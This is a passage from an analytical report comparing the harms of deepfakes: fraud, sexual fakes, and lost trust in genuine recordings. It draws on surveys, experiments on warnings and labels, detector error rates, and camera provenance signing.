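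The last two rows are closer to the question of deception. *The Synthetic Media Shift* (Chrysidis, Papadopoulos and Papadopoulos, 2026) covers about 86,000 notes that X users attached to misleading video posts. The number of notes about AI video jumped after the releases of Sora 2 and Veo 3.1, but 75.6% of all the notes concerned genuine footage with a false description, such as an old explosion presented as a new one. Being able to spot every AI clip would not protect a viewer from those posts. Full Fact's figure for AI fakes, from *AI-Generated Disinformation in the UK* (2026), is higher, but fact-checkers choose what to check and may be drawn to such fakes.

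None of these percentages can serve as the p in the credibility formula, which differs with the kind of recording and its source.

How common people think deepfakes are also affects their trust in recordings, and surveys give some idea of this. In *A deep dive into deepfakes that demean, defraud and disinform* (2024), a survey by the British communications regulator Ofcom, 43% of people aged 16 and over said they had seen at least one deepfake in the previous six months. In a survey by the British consumer organisation Which?, half of social media users believed they saw deepfake videos at least once a day. The surveys asked different questions, so they can't show how fast exposure grew, and neither could check whether the videos really were deepfakes.

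### Three paths

As fakes become common, people could start refusing to act on any video, genuine or not, and fraud could fall because scammers would find fewer victims. If this happened, people tested each year on the same genuine clips would reject more of them, scammers would convince a smaller share of the people they approached, and total losses would fall. Falling losses alone would not be enough evidence, because banks and phone companies also block fraud.

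Both harms could instead rise if people come to doubt the clips in their feeds but still trust a caller with a familiar face. The same tests would then show more false alarms, and fraud losses would grow in cases where investigators had confirmed the use of generated video.

Or people could stop judging a recording by how it looks and rely on who supplied it and through which channel, as Harris advises. Both harms would then level off. Scammers would keep making fakes, but call-back checks would stop many of the payments, and viewers would still believe footage from sources they trusted. Experiments would show belief in a clip depending more each year on its publisher and less on its appearance, and fraud records would show attempts rising while losses stayed flat.

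Social networks don't yet give viewers much help with this. Rijsbosch, Bekavac and colleagues (2026), in *Drowning in AI Slop*, uploaded AI-generated files carrying standard provenance signals to Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. The platforms labelled 61% of them and often stripped out the signals. Among deepfakes that experts had identified in posts on sensitive public topics, only 33% carried a platform label, and those deepfakes had a median of 160,000 views. The experts' definition, based on European Union law, also covers realistic fakes of places and events.

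Labelling seems to be improving. An earlier 2026 test that Rijsbosch and colleagues cite found that YouTube labelled about half of uploaded AI content, TikTok a third and Instagram 14%, though the test used files from fewer AI companies. But an AI label shows only how a clip was made, so viewers who want to judge a genuine video by its source still have to find out who filmed it.

Users' notes on X are a more hopeful sign. Chrysidis and colleagues found that raters with different political views agreed on 36% of flagged AI videos, compared with about 30% of genuine videos with false descriptions. But the first note on an AI video took longer to appear, a median of 11.3 hours after posting. AI videos were also over-represented among the most viral misleading posts, so many people had probably seen them before any note appeared.

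### Why more suspicion need not mean less fraud

Growing suspicion may not reduce fraud, because fakes are also getting cheaper. Suppose a scammer has $10,000 to spend. At $50 per attempt, he can approach 200 people, and if he convinces 5% of them, he gets 10 victims. A few years later, an attempt costs $1, but people have become so wary that he convinces only 1%. The same money now pays for 10,000 attempts and gets him 100 victims.

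With a budget B, a cost per attempt c and a success rate q, the number of victims is

B × q ÷ c.

Suspicion reduces the number of victims only if it cuts the success rate by a larger factor than technology cuts the cost. In the example, the cost fell to a fiftieth, so the success rate would have to fall from 5% to below 0.1%.

The cheaper campaign also spreads more distrust. At $50 per attempt, the fraudsters approach 190 people without convincing them, compared with 9,900 at $1. Each of those people has a new reason to doubt the next video, even if it is genuine.

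The example exaggerates the effect of cheaper fakes because it leaves out labour. A fake may cost almost nothing, but somebody usually has to talk to the victim and move the money. Surfshark, a privacy software company, describes an operation that took $35 million from more than 6,000 people, in which call-centre agents persuaded victims to keep investing. If this work costs $200 per victim, each victim costs the scammer c ÷ q + $200. That comes to $1,200 with the expensive fakes and $300 with the cheap ones, so his $10,000 gets him 33 victims instead of eight. This is a fourfold increase instead of a tenfold one.

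If the work costs $5,000 per victim, cheap fakes raise the number of victims by less than a fifth. For scams that depend on weeks of conversation, a chatbot that can hold those conversations may therefore be worth more to criminals than a better video generator.

### Why doubting videos may not help on a private call

General doubt about video may not protect someone who gets a call from a familiar face or voice. Deccan Chronicle's *AI-Powered Scams Drain Household Finances as Fraudsters Target Victims* (2026) opens with a typical scene, in which a caller who sounds like a shaken grandson says he has had an accident and needs money before anyone finds out. His grandmother wants to help because she loves him, the urgency discourages her from checking, and the secrecy stops her asking anyone else. When a fake finance director calls a payments clerk, the pressure comes from the director's authority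 instead of affection. Khalil argues that a convincing face or voice adds to the pressure, but that the failure usually lies in how a company approves payments.

The grandmother wants to know whether her grandson is hurt, not whether recordings in general are reliable. She may have spent the morning laughing at fake clips and still believe the caller without contradicting herself, because nearly every earlier call in her grandson's voice came from him, however many fakes appear in her feed.

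Her mistake is to treat this call like all the others. Suppose ten out of a million calls that seem to come from relatives are fake. A call chosen at random is then 99.999% likely to be genuine. But if all ten fake callers demand immediate, secret payment, and only ten of the genuine callers do, a call with that demand is as likely to be fake as real. The demand is a much better warning than anything in the voice or picture.

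Some distrust of recordings could still carry over to phone calls. A grandmother who knows that software can clone voices has a reason to hang up and ring her grandson back, which wouldn't have occurred to most people ten years ago. The experiments on distrust don't show how often people do this.

### What happened with unwanted phone calls

Something similar has already happened to phone calls. Automatic dialling made it very cheap to call millions of people, and many of them stopped picking up. In a 2020 Pew Research Center survey, only 19% of Americans said they generally answered cellphone calls from unknown numbers. Another 67% didn't answer but would check a voicemail, and 14% ignored both the call and any voicemail.

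Unwanted calls made it harder for honest callers to get an answer. The response rate to Pew's telephone polls fell from 36% in 1997 to 6% in 2018, though unwanted calls were only one cause, since much of the fall came before the worst of the automated calling. Doctors' surgeries and schools presumably also had more trouble reaching people.

Phone fraud continued despite widespread suspicion of calls. Losses that Americans reported to the Federal Trade Commission from scams that began with a phone call rose from less than $500 million in 2020 to more than $900 million in 2024. Some of the increase may reflect more reporting, and losses might have been higher if everyone had kept answering. Even if people become only a fifth as likely to answer, a scammer who can dial five times as many numbers for the same money reaches as many of them as before.

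This precedent supports the scenario in which both harms rise, but it is imperfect. A phone shows the number before anyone answers, so people can ignore strangers and still take calls from friends. An honest stranger can leave a message. A bystander who posts a video of a crime has no equivalent option, so suspicion could harm honest witnesses more than it harmed honest callers.

Ignoring a call also stops that scam completely, but someone who ignores a fake advertisement can still get a call from a fake executive the next day. In that respect, doubt about video may protect people even less than their caution about unknown numbers did. Most people can ignore a stranger's call with little harm to anyone else, but if a whole town ignores a genuine video of bribery, everyone in it is harmed.

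### Fraud, sexual fakes and distrust over the same years

If suspicion were reducing fraud, distrust should have risen in recent years and deepfake fraud should have fallen. The available data are too patchy to test this properly. The FBI has published AI-related losses only for 2025, so there is no American trend yet. Khalil reports counts of deepfake attacks compiled by the voice-AI company Resemble AI. These go up to mid-2026, but they come from news reports and mix video with images and sound.

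| Series | Earlier figure | Later figure |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine voice clips that players called fake (Müller and Choong) | 27.3% in 2021 | 35.9% in 2026 |
| AI-generated child sexual abuse videos (Internet Watch Foundation) | 13 in 2024 | 3,443 in 2025 |
| Deepfake scams in Hong Kong police records | 3 from 2023 to mid-2024 | 0 from January to May 2026 |
| Deepfake incidents of all kinds (Surfshark) | 150 in 2024 | 580 in the first half of 2025 |
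| Deepfake attacks of all kinds (Resemble AI) | 1,567 in 2025 | 821 in the first half of 2026 |

Sexual fakes show the clearest growth, and *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) gives part of the reason. Civitai, a website for sharing AI models, has become the main distributor of models that specialise in sexual content, and other users supply instructions for making custom videos in minutes. Police records add little to the Internet Watch Foundation's counts. When a British MP asked how many reports of sexual deepfakes the police had recorded in each of the last three years, the Home Office's reply referred to a count of threats to share intimate photographs or films (Parallel Parliament, *Intimate Image Abuse*, 2026).

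Distrust also rose, but only in a test of voices, and the genuine clips were changed between the two rounds. Fraud shows no clear trend, and Hong Kong's police numbers are too small to establish one.

The two incident counts seem to conflict. Surfshark's nearly quadrupled in half the time, while Resemble AI's half-year figure for 2026 is only about 5% above half of its 2025 total. The counts cover different periods, so growth may have slowed. But reporters may also have lost interest as deepfakes became ordinary, so attacks could be rising even if the count is flat. Late reports could also still raise the 2026 figure. More than 80% of Resemble AI's 2025 incidents had no disclosed financial loss, so its count is an even weaker measure of money stolen than of attacks.

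More fakes also don't necessarily mean more fraud. Khalil cites figures from Pindrop, a voice-security company that monitored more than 1.2 billion calls to businesses. In 2024, deepfake activity in those calls rose by 680%, while fraud attempts rose by 26%. If 10 of 1,000 fraud attempts had used a cloned voice the year before, 78 of 1,260 would have done so in 2024. Cloned voices would account for 68 of the 260 additional attempts, and some of those callers might have tried the same fraud without AI. These figures cover only sound, and Pindrop sells protection against such calls.

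The series can't show whether suspicion has prevented any fraud, because nobody has measured both in the same population. Researchers in one country could test every year whether the same residents recognize genuine videos as real, ask how many scam calls and messages they received, and have investigators check a random sample of fraud cases for generated video. If the residents who became most suspicious lost less money per scam attempt, suspicion would probably be protecting them, although they might also be more careful in other ways.

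Even if suspicion of video reduced fraud, it would do much less for victims of sexual fakes, which hurt people even when nobody is fooled. If people grow warier while the tools get cheaper, sexual abuse and harassment could make up a growing share of the direct harm, even if total fraud losses stop rising.

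## Can the two harms be measured on one scale?

Measuring whether sexual abuse makes up a growing share of direct harm requires deciding how much stolen money is as harmful as one fake nude picture. Comparing fraud with lost trust requires a similar decision, and different measures give different answers.

### Five measures of the same three cases

The table applies five measures to the payments clerk, the schoolgirl and the town with the bribery video. Some details are invented to fill out the examples.

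| Measure | The clerk's employer | The schoolgirl | The town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money lost | $400,000 | Little or none | Unknown, perhaps some overpriced building work |
| People harmed | A few | One, and her family | Thousands, most of them slightly |
| Severity for the worst affected | The clerk may lose her job | Months of fear and shame | An honest builder may lose contracts |
| Reversibility | The bank may recover some of the money | Nobody can recall every copy | The council can reopen the case if someone authenticates the video |
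| Who bears the cost | The firm, and perhaps its insurer | The girl | The public, including people who never saw the video |

Money makes fraud look like the main harm, and the number of people affected favours distrust. Severity and reversibility both point to sexual abuse.

Measuring harm in money almost leaves out child victims. People aged 17 or under made 355 of the AI-related complaints that the FBI received in 2025, with total losses of $126,391. The 214 AI-related complaints that the FBI labelled as crimes against children had combined losses of $9,866, about a quarter of the average loss for a single AI-related complaint.

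Counting victims reverses the order. The FBI's 22,364 AI-related complaints would represent about 160,000 victims if only 14% reported, the rate used in the $6.3 billion estimate. In the RMIT survey, 7% of adults reported AI-generated image abuse. If Americans matched the average of the three countries surveyed, that would be about 18 million people in the United States. The survey covered abuse at any time since the respondent turned 18, so the two numbers aren't directly comparable. But if a tenth of those 18 million suffered the abuse in 2025, they would outnumber the victims of AI-related online crime by more than ten to one.

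On the same rough numbers, the total harm from image abuse would equal the FBI's entire $893 million if each victim's harm were valued at $485, and the $6.3 billion estimate if it were valued at about $3,400. Many victims would presumably pay more than that to undo what happened.

Severity is harder to put on a common scale. British law grades child abuse material by severity, and the most serious class, Category A, covers penetrative sexual activity, sadism and sexual activity with an animal, according to the Internet Watch Foundation's *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). This scale ranks videos by what they show, which is a poor guide to how much each one hurts a child, and it has no obvious equivalent for a scam or a wrongly doubted recording.

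Distrust often harms somebody other than the person who doubts. When a viewer dismisses a genuine video of a beating, the man who was beaten may lose his case, though the viewer loses nothing. This is one reason nobody reports false alarms. The usual fraud totals also leave out some of the financial costs. The Consumer Federation of America says its estimates exclude the indirect legal and administrative costs of scams and online crime, and they wouldn't include a company's bill for proving that a video is genuine either.

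### How much checking would cost as much as the fraud

One way to compare fraud with distrust is to ask how much extra time people would have to spend checking recordings before that time was worth as much as the stolen money. If L is the annual loss, N the number of adults and w the value of an hour, the break-even time in minutes per adult is

60 × L ÷ (N × w).

The United States has about 263 million adults. The FBI's $893 million comes to about $3.40 per adult, or just under seven minutes of time a year if an hour is worth $30. The Federation's $6.3 billion comes to about $24 per adult, or 48 minutes.

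Seven minutes a year is about eight seconds a week, and the average adult could easily spend at least that long wondering whether genuine clips are real. The larger estimate requires 55 seconds a week, which is less obvious. Nobody appears to have measured how long people actually spend.

The result also depends on which fraud figure is used. *The harm of deepfakes* cites an estimate that AI-enabled financial fraud cost over $12.5 billion in 2023, which would raise the break-even time to 95 minutes. But $12.5 billion is also the FBI's total for all online crime reported that year, so the estimate is probably mislabelled. Neither of the 2025 figures counts video fraud separately. If a fifth of the FBI's $893 million involved generated video, the break-even time for those losses would be about 80 seconds a year.

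Adding up small costs in this way also leaves out how badly a large loss hurts one person. Economists often assume that an extra dollar matters half as much to someone with twice the wealth. Suppose a retiree with savings of $150,000 loses $145,000, the average loss in an AI-related investment complaint. On that assumption, the retiree suffers about 3.5 times as much as 42,600 people with the same savings would suffer in total if they split the loss equally, at about $3.40 each. If every loss in the FBI's figure were that ruinous, the break-even time would rise from seven minutes to about 24.

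Time spent checking is also hard to classify, because it could count toward either harm. When a clerk calls her director back before paying an invoice, the two minutes are arguably part of the harm done by fraud, just as money spent on locks is part of the harm done by burglary. They could also count as harm from lost trust, because she no longer believes what she sees on a call.

Which harm is larger can depend on how the time people spend on checks is classified. Suppose the average adult spends ten extra minutes a year on checks, half on requests for money and half on clips in a feed. If all ten minutes count as distrust, distrust costs $5.00 per adult and fraud costs $3.40. If the checks on requests for money count as fraud instead, fraud costs $5.90 and distrust costs $2.50.

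The calculation counts only time and stolen money. It leaves out the distress of fraud victims and the kind of distrust that takes no time, which may be the most harmful kind. For example, the townspeople who dismissed the bribery video spent less time on it than they would have spent complaining to the council.

### What would have happened anyway

Even perfect totals wouldn't show how much harm the tools cause, because some of the harm counted would have happened without them. Investment scammers were stealing from people by text message before they could make fake videos of a prime minister speaking, and the FBI notes that people have manipulated video and audio for decades. If scammers would have stolen 70% of the $893 million by other means, AI added only $268 million, and the break-even time falls to two minutes.

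The right percentage surely differs between schemes. An investment scammer without a deepfake can buy an ordinary advertisement, but a criminal who needs to pass an online lender's face check has fewer alternatives. Nobody has measured these percentages, and victims can't supply them because they don't know whether a worse fake would have worked.

Distrust of recordings is also hard to attribute to deepfakes. People may doubt a video because they dislike the politician in it or the channel that broadcast it. They may also have heard a lot about deepfakes without seeing any. *The harm of deepfakes* summarises a survey of 764 people in which those who had seen deepfakes, and those who worried about them, were more sceptical of news on social media. The survey can't show whether deepfakes made people sceptical or whether sceptical people notice and worry about deepfakes more.

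It's also debatable whether distrust caused by talk about deepfakes should count against the tools. An accurate news story about the Arup theft exists only because of the theft, so any doubt it causes is an indirect effect of the technology. But when a headline presents a forecast of 8 million deepfakes as a count, the writer could have avoided the extra alarm. Both kinds of doubt might count for somebody deciding whether to restrict the tools, since fewer fakes would mean fewer stories. The exaggeration matters more to an editor deciding how to write about them.

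### The argument that the fears are overblown

Simon, Altay and Mercier (2023), in *Misinformation reloaded?*, argue that fears about generative AI and misinformation are overblown. They say false content was already plentiful and easy to produce, yet the average internet user saw very little of it. A small, very active group consumes most of it, and its members are distinguished by strong partisanship or low trust in institutions, not better access. AI can increase the supply, but it doesn't increase demand or the time people have to look.

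They also doubt that more realistic fakes will make much difference. Forgers have long been able to make convincing pictures with Photoshop, but many people who spread misinformation just use a genuine picture with a false caption. Most people get their news from a few mainstream outlets and would never see the better fakes.

Citing earlier research, Simon and colleagues estimate that AI would have to increase the appeal of misinformation 20 to 100 times as much as that of reliable news for both to gain as many extra views, because people view much less misinformation to begin with. Suppose that, of 1,000 news items people view, 990 are reliable and ten are false. If AI makes reliable news 1% more appealing, it gains about ten views. The false items would have to become 100% more appealing to gain as many.

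This is a good argument against the fear that AI will give people a great many false beliefs, but it is weaker against the fear of lost trust, because a viewer can start to doubt recordings without seeing any misinformation. The 21% share of AI clips on a new YouTube Shorts account also suggests that such clips are far more common in some feeds than misinformation was in the studies that Simon and colleagues cite.

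In *Don't Panic Yet*, Simon and Altay (2025) accept that people may become more sceptical of new information online, but they found little evidence of this beyond the German experiment by Weikmann and colleagues, which they call small-scale. They expect established news providers to lose little trust, because trust in news depends on partisanship, habit and other factors that AI doesn't directly affect. They cite an analysis of studies covering more than 194,000 participants in 40 countries, which found that people were good at spotting false news but too sceptical of true news. That analysis concerned news rather than recordings, so it suggests that excessive doubt has causes other than generated video.

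The listening game has since produced some evidence that doubt is growing, but it tested only voices and used different clips in each round. Simon and Altay's reassurance about established outlets also offers little help to a bystander who films something on a phone, because no trusted source vouches for the video. In their 2023 paper with Mercier, they acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from wealthy democracies with competitive media, and that the effects could be worse elsewhere. That evidence leaves out countries such as Sudan, where a rumour led many people to doubt genuine footage of Hemedti.

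On the liar's dividend, Simon and colleagues argue that a false denial doesn't depend on the technology. Donald Trump had questioned the authenticity of the *Access Hollywood* tape by 2017, when few people had heard of deepfakes. They think it matters more whether listeners already trust the person making the denial. This fits the American experiments in which false denials worked better against written stories than against video.

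They add that exaggerated warnings can themselves reduce trust in accurate news and draw attention away from scams and non-consensual pornography.

A wider dispute about misinformation bears on how to separate these causes. Ecker, Tay and colleagues (2025), in *Why Misinformation Must Not Be Ignored*, reject the claims that misinformation is too rare to matter and that it doesn't affect behaviour. Altay and Mercier (2026), in *Misinformation is a symptom*, reply that the myth linking vaccines to autism shapes some people's beliefs, but that this doesn't show it makes them refuse vaccines. They think polarisation and mistrust make such claims appealing. Tay, van der Linden and colleagues (2026), in *Misinformation is both a symptom and a cause*, answer that the influence runs both ways, so a fair total has to include indirect effects.

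The same could be true of doubt about recordings. A voter who already distrusts journalists may believe a politician who calls a genuine video fake, and then distrust the journalists more for broadcasting it. The voter's distrust began with politics, but the existence of deepfakes made the politician's claim easier to believe. Subtracting all the distrust attributed to politics would therefore also subtract some of the harm that the tools helped to cause.

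### Published rankings

Published incident counts tend to put fraud first, partly because of how people compile them. The AI Incident Database collects public reports of harm involving AI. TechRound reports that the news site Cybernews analyzed the database's 346 incidents from 2025 and found that 179 involved fake audio, video or images. Fraud accounted for 107 of those 179, or about 60%. In *AI Incident Roundup*, Atherton (2026) describes impersonation for profit, especially in fake investment schemes, as the largest group among the 108 incidents added between November 2025 and January 2026.

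Surfshark combined the same database with cases from Resemble AI, going back to 2017, and found a much smaller share for fraud. Fraud was involved in 31% of deepfake incidents, explicit content in 23%, and political uses in 22%. Lost trust isn't one of Surfshark's three main categories. Its dataset includes only cases the press covered, and reporters are unlikely to write about a viewer who stopped believing genuine videos.

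Counts like these also depend on where people look. The AI Incident Database (2026) captures only a fraction of what happens, according to its roundup for February to April. During that period, its editor searched news from southeastern Europe for cases the database had missed. Such a search can raise the count even if harm does not increase.

Incidents also vary in how much harm they involve. TechRound's examples include a woman in Florida who lost $15,000 after hearing a clone of her daughter's voice, and a British widow who lost £500,000 to someone posing as the actor Jason Momoa. The OECD's *Global Surge in AI-Driven Fraud and Deepfake Scams* (2026) is a single entry in its incident monitor, but it covers $893 million of American losses, £1.28 billion of British fraud and a wave of online gambling fraud in Africa.

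Opinion surveys give more prominence to false information, but they often ask about it directly. Simon and Altay cite a survey of AI researchers in which 86% were seriously worried that AI would spread falsehoods, and 79% that people would use it to manipulate public opinion. In another survey, of eight countries, 84% of people were concerned about the use of AI to make fake content. Those people could have been thinking of a scam call, a fake nude or an election. These results measure worry, and none compares fraud with doubt about genuine recordings.

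*The harm of deepfakes* summarises an experiment by Kugler and colleagues that came closer to ranking harms. Its 1,953 participants rated deepfake pornography as the most harmful, blameworthy and deserving of punishment. But the experiment dealt with pornography and defamation, so it can't show how people would rank either against fraud or lost trust.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* does not rank the two harms. It covers scams, blackmail and sexual fakes in one section and the possible erosion of public trust in another. It says that most evidence on harm from fake content comes from incident databases rather than studies of whole populations, and that there is little agreement among experts on how common AI-enabled extortion is. Not ranking the harms seems reasonable given such poor evidence.

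### Data that would allow a comparison

Researchers could start by asking one random sample of the population about all three harms over the same 12 months. They could ask whether anyone had used a generated video to take the respondent's money, whether anyone had made a sexual fake of them, and whether anyone had refused to believe a genuine recording they needed others to accept. The last question is about the person with the recording because that person is usually the one harmed by the doubt. Everyone who answered yes could then report the money and working days they lost, how distressed they were, and whether the harm still affected them a year later.

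Researchers would still need a way to weigh distress against money. They could ask people to choose between two outcomes, such as losing $5,000 or having their daughter's classmates share a fake nude of her. Answers would vary widely, and some people would refuse to choose. But if fraud ranked first, or last, under nearly every set of weights, the disagreement wouldn't matter much.

Researchers could estimate how much the tools add to each harm by finding a video service that reached some countries months before others. They could then compare countries that had the service with those that didn't yet, looking at changes in fraud losses and in how often people rejected the same genuine clips. The comparison would still miss the effects of fakes that crossed borders and news coverage that reached both groups.

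The largest gap in the evidence concerns genuine recordings that people ignored. Researchers could take a random sample of bystander videos sent to newsrooms and police complaints bodies, record which ones staff dropped because they might be AI-made, and pay for a full investigation of those. A few wrongly dropped videos of serious crimes could matter more than all the time people spend checking clips.

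## Do remedies for one harm make the other worse?

A remedy that only makes people more suspicious of video may prevent some fraud but also lead them to mistake more real videos for fakes. Other remedies can avoid that trade-off but still do nothing for people who, like the schoolgirl, are hurt by a fake that fools no one.

### Warnings and training

In *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes*, Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow (2022) tested a short warning that computers can now make people appear to say things they never said. In one experiment, 1,396 Americans watched an actor play a politician who wanted doctors to try essential oils on cancer patients before conventional medicine. About half saw the real video and the rest saw a face-swapped version. In each group, about half saw the warning above the clip.

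The warning raised viewers' belief that the clip was a deepfake by 0.5 points on a seven-point scale for the fake version and by 0.73 points for the genuine one. The difference between the two increases was small enough to be due to chance.

The second experiment used genuine footage from 2002 in which Mitt Romney promised to protect a woman's right to choose an abortion. All 1,925 participants knew that he was a Republican, so the promise may have surprised them. The warning raised the share who thought the footage was fake from 24.2% to 34.6%. It also cut the share who said Romney had ever supported access to abortion by 14.1 percentage points, leaving people with a less accurate idea of his record.

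The warning changed how readily viewers called a clip fake, but it didn't make them better at telling fake clips from real ones. These viewers read the warning directly above the clip, whereas most people hear about deepfakes in the news, perhaps days before they see a disputed video. The effect may fade in that time, or repeated warnings may strengthen it.

In *The continued influence of AI-generated deepfake videos despite transparency warnings*, Clark and Lewandowsky (2026) tested a case much like the planning official's. Viewers watched a video, apparently filmed secretly in a bar, of a fictional local official admitting he had taken a bribe. The table shows the share of viewers who thought he was guilty and gave the video as a reason.

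| Message before the video | Fake video | Genuine video |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.5% | 89.7% |
| General warning that deepfakes exist | 62.5% | 82.1% |
| Warning that this video is a deepfake | 47.1% | 65.8% |

When noise from a slot machine drowned out the confession, the figure was 10.4%.

The general warning lowered belief in the official's guilt by 24 points for the fake video and about 8 points for the genuine one, which is roughly what a useful warning should do. However, each group had only about 40 people, and the warnings' effects on ratings of his guilt did not differ significantly between the two videos. Viewers who got the general warning treated the video as weaker evidence, but they were no more likely to say it was fake. Clark and Lewandowsky recommend against using general warnings.

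Training might work better because it can teach people what to look for. In *Designing Effective Digital Literacy Interventions for Boosting Deepfake Discernment*, Geissler, Robertson and Feuerriegel (2025) compared five short lessons with no lesson among 1,200 Americans. The lessons included written tips, a game of finding mistakes, and practice with feedback. They improved people's accuracy in identifying AI images by up to 13 percentage points without making them reject more genuine photographs. The test used still images, though, and some tips covered mistakes, such as merged fingers, that newer tools make less often.

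In *Fooling the Mind Twice*, Hashmi, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) asked 110 people to judge whether videos with sound were real or fake. They showed each person 40 clips from each of two collections, gave the right answer after each clip, and then showed the same clips again. Accuracy rose from 63.3% to 68.0% for one collection and from 59.5% to 68.2% for the other. People called real clips fake as often as before, so the share of fakes they missed must have fallen by about 9 and 17 percentage points, twice the gain in accuracy, because half the clips were fake.

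This looks like better sensitivity, but participants may have remembered some of the clips, and the study had no comparison group without feedback. Participants were still wrong about nearly a third of the clips whose answers they had already seen. Both studies suggest that training can reduce misses without adding false alarms, but neither tested people on videos they had not seen before.

### What labels do to fakes and to everything else

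A label applies to one recording, so in principle it needn't make people doubt other recordings. In an early test, reported in *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* (2024), Tenhundfeld, Weber and colleagues showed 204 people about 50 short clips of Joe Biden, each labelled "actual video" or "Deepfake". Participants later correctly remembered 93.8% of the fakes and 84.2% of the genuine clips.

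Labels therefore worked well, but people misremembered genuine clips as fake (about 16 in 100) more often than fakes as genuine (6 in 100). Platforms can't expect results this good, because they don't label every clip. Some of the fake statements were also outlandish, such as Biden supporting a more "politically correct" name for the White House.

Remembering that a video is fake doesn't stop it from influencing people. In the bribery experiment, 47% of those who saw a labelled fake still judged the official guilty based on it. Clark and Lewandowsky found a similar effect with an AI-generated video in which a fictional vegan influencer confessed to eating meat. Half of the viewers who had read the label and agreed that the video was fake still relied on it to conclude that she had eaten meat.

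A larger experiment with 1,250 British adults supports this result. In *Credibility attacks do not enhance the impact of deepfake warnings*, Spearing, Norgard and colleagues (2026) made a deepfake of a witness who accused a politician of a hit-and-run. A label reduced the damage to the politician but didn't remove it.

The accused person was fictional in all these experiments. Viewers may have judged the person as they would a film character, whom they can call guilty while knowing that the film is made up. Still, the experiments provide more direct evidence than Harris had for his idea that a fake can affect how viewers see someone even when they don't believe it.

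Labels can also change how people judge unlabelled recordings. In *Implied Authenticity Effect?*, Pawelczyk, Dimmery and Yan showed 877 German Instagram users 12 posts, six of which had AI-made or AI-altered images. Some participants saw labels on half of the AI images. Belief in the labelled images fell by 0.27 standard deviations, while belief in unlabelled images rose by about a fifth as much.

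That rise is good for genuine images but bad if the unlabelled image is fake. Suppose the effects carry over to video, and every labelled fake loses 0.27 standard deviations in credibility while every unlabelled fake gains 0.054. Labels would then reduce average belief in fakes only if platforms labelled more than one fake in six, the point at which the losses and gains cancel out (0.27 × 1/6 = 0.054 × 5/6). Rijsbosch and colleagues found platform labels on 33% of the deepfakes they identified, which would be enough for a small overall benefit. But a fraudster whose fake had no label would still gain from the labels on other fakes.

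AI labels can also make people doubt accurate information. In two experiments with 11,044 people, *The Unintended Consequences of Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* found that labelling an AI image lowered belief in the accompanying political news, even when the news was true.

Labels also don't help much when people already suspect a genuine picture. Adena, Alabrese and colleagues (2025) showed 2,870 British adults a news article with either a real agency photograph or a matching AI image. Many of those who saw the real photograph thought it was AI-made, and labels did little to correct the mistake. People who made this mistake were about 10 percentage points less likely to want the outlet's newsletter.

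### Why detectors flag so many genuine videos

Software can judge far more videos than people can, and often more accurately. Hashmi and colleagues cite earlier research in which detectors correctly classified between 87.5% and 97.5% of the clips from one of their collections. People averaged 63.3% on the same clips.

Detectors learn from examples, so they do worse on videos from unfamiliar tools. A program trained on face swaps may learn to detect blurring where the new face meets the neck. A text-to-video tool generates the face and neck together, so it leaves no such join. Compression on social networks can also remove the small traces that a detector relies on.

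Makers of fakes can adapt to detectors too. *How Relevant is the Turing Test in the Age of Sophisbots?* (Boneh, Grotto and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a detector that looks for unnatural blinking, which might work for a while but would encourage developers to make fakes with natural blinking. Someone with enough access to a detector can also train a generator against it until the detector misses its fakes.

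False alarms are a problem even when a detector works as advertised. Suppose a platform receives 100,000 videos, of which 1% are fake, and its detector catches 90% of the fakes and wrongly flags 5% of the genuine videos. It catches 900 fakes and flags 4,950 genuine videos, so about 85% of the videos it flags are genuine. If the fakes all came from a new tool and the detector caught only 60% of them, it would miss 400 instead of 100 and still flag 4,950 genuine videos.

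The platform could set the detector to flag only videos it rates as almost certainly fake. If the false alarm rate fell to 0.1%, the detector would flag only 99 genuine videos. But it might then catch only half the fakes and miss the other 500.

A detector's false alarm could do more harm than an individual viewer's, because the platform may show it to everyone as a label. In the bribery experiment, a false label on the genuine video cut the share of participants who thought the official was guilty based on the video from 89.7% to 65.8%. Platforms would do less damage if they used a detector to choose videos for human review, though that takes time and money.

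Detectors are better suited to an online lender's identity checks than to videos on social media. Fakes are probably more common in the identity checks, and a genuine customer whom the software rejects can prove their identity in another way. If the software wrongly flags a stranger's video of a crime, people may dismiss it without checking further.

### Signed recordings and the people who can't sign

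A provenance record helps people recognise genuine recordings, whereas a detector looks for fakes. The process has four steps.

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short string of characters that acts as the file's fingerprint. If anyone changes the file, even slightly, the hash changes too.
2. A chip in the camera signs the hash with a secret key. The camera then attaches the signature to the file, often with the time and place of recording.
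3. Anyone can use a matching public key to check that the signature came from that camera and that nobody has altered the file since.
4. If someone edits the video with software that supports the system, the software adds its own signed entry describing the changes.

A valid signature proves that a camera recorded the file, but not that the event was real. Boneh and colleagues point out that a forger can use a signing camera to film a deepfake on a screen, though the location or other details in the record may expose the trick.

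When someone shares a signed video on a social network, the original signature often no longer matches, because the network usually makes a smaller copy with a different hash. To keep the video verifiable, the network would have to check the original's record and then sign its own copy.

Leica, Sony and Google have sold cameras or phones that can sign photographs under a shared standard called C2PA, but not every step between the camera and the viewer supports it. The platforms that Rijsbosch and colleagues audited often stripped provenance signals from AI-made files. The audit doesn't show how often platforms preserve the provenance data that a camera attaches to a genuine recording.

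If signing became common, it would protect signed recordings but make unsigned ones more suspect. Suppose there are 900 genuine recordings and 100 fakes, and forgers can't get valid signatures. When nothing is signed, 10% of unsigned recordings are fake. If 800 of the genuine recordings are signed, 200 recordings remain unsigned, and half of those are fake.

| Share of genuine recordings with a signature | Unsigned genuine recordings | Unsigned fakes | Share of unsigned recordings that are fake |
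|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| 50% | 450 | 100 | 18% |
| 80% | 180 | 100 | 36% |
| 95% | 45 | 100 | 69% |

By the last row, a viewer who knows only that a recording is unsigned should think it is probably fake, even though the number of fakes hasn't grown and the unsigned genuine recordings are as truthful as before. For now, patchy adoption of signing somewhat protects people who make unsigned recordings, because a signature can be missing for many innocent reasons.

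The last 45 genuine recordings would come disproportionately from people who can't afford a recent phone and from witnesses who removed the provenance record because it could help the police or an armed group find them. Boneh and colleagues warn that provenance systems could expose dissidents and minorities in this way. A witness in danger may have to either keep the record and be traceable or remove it and be disbelieved.

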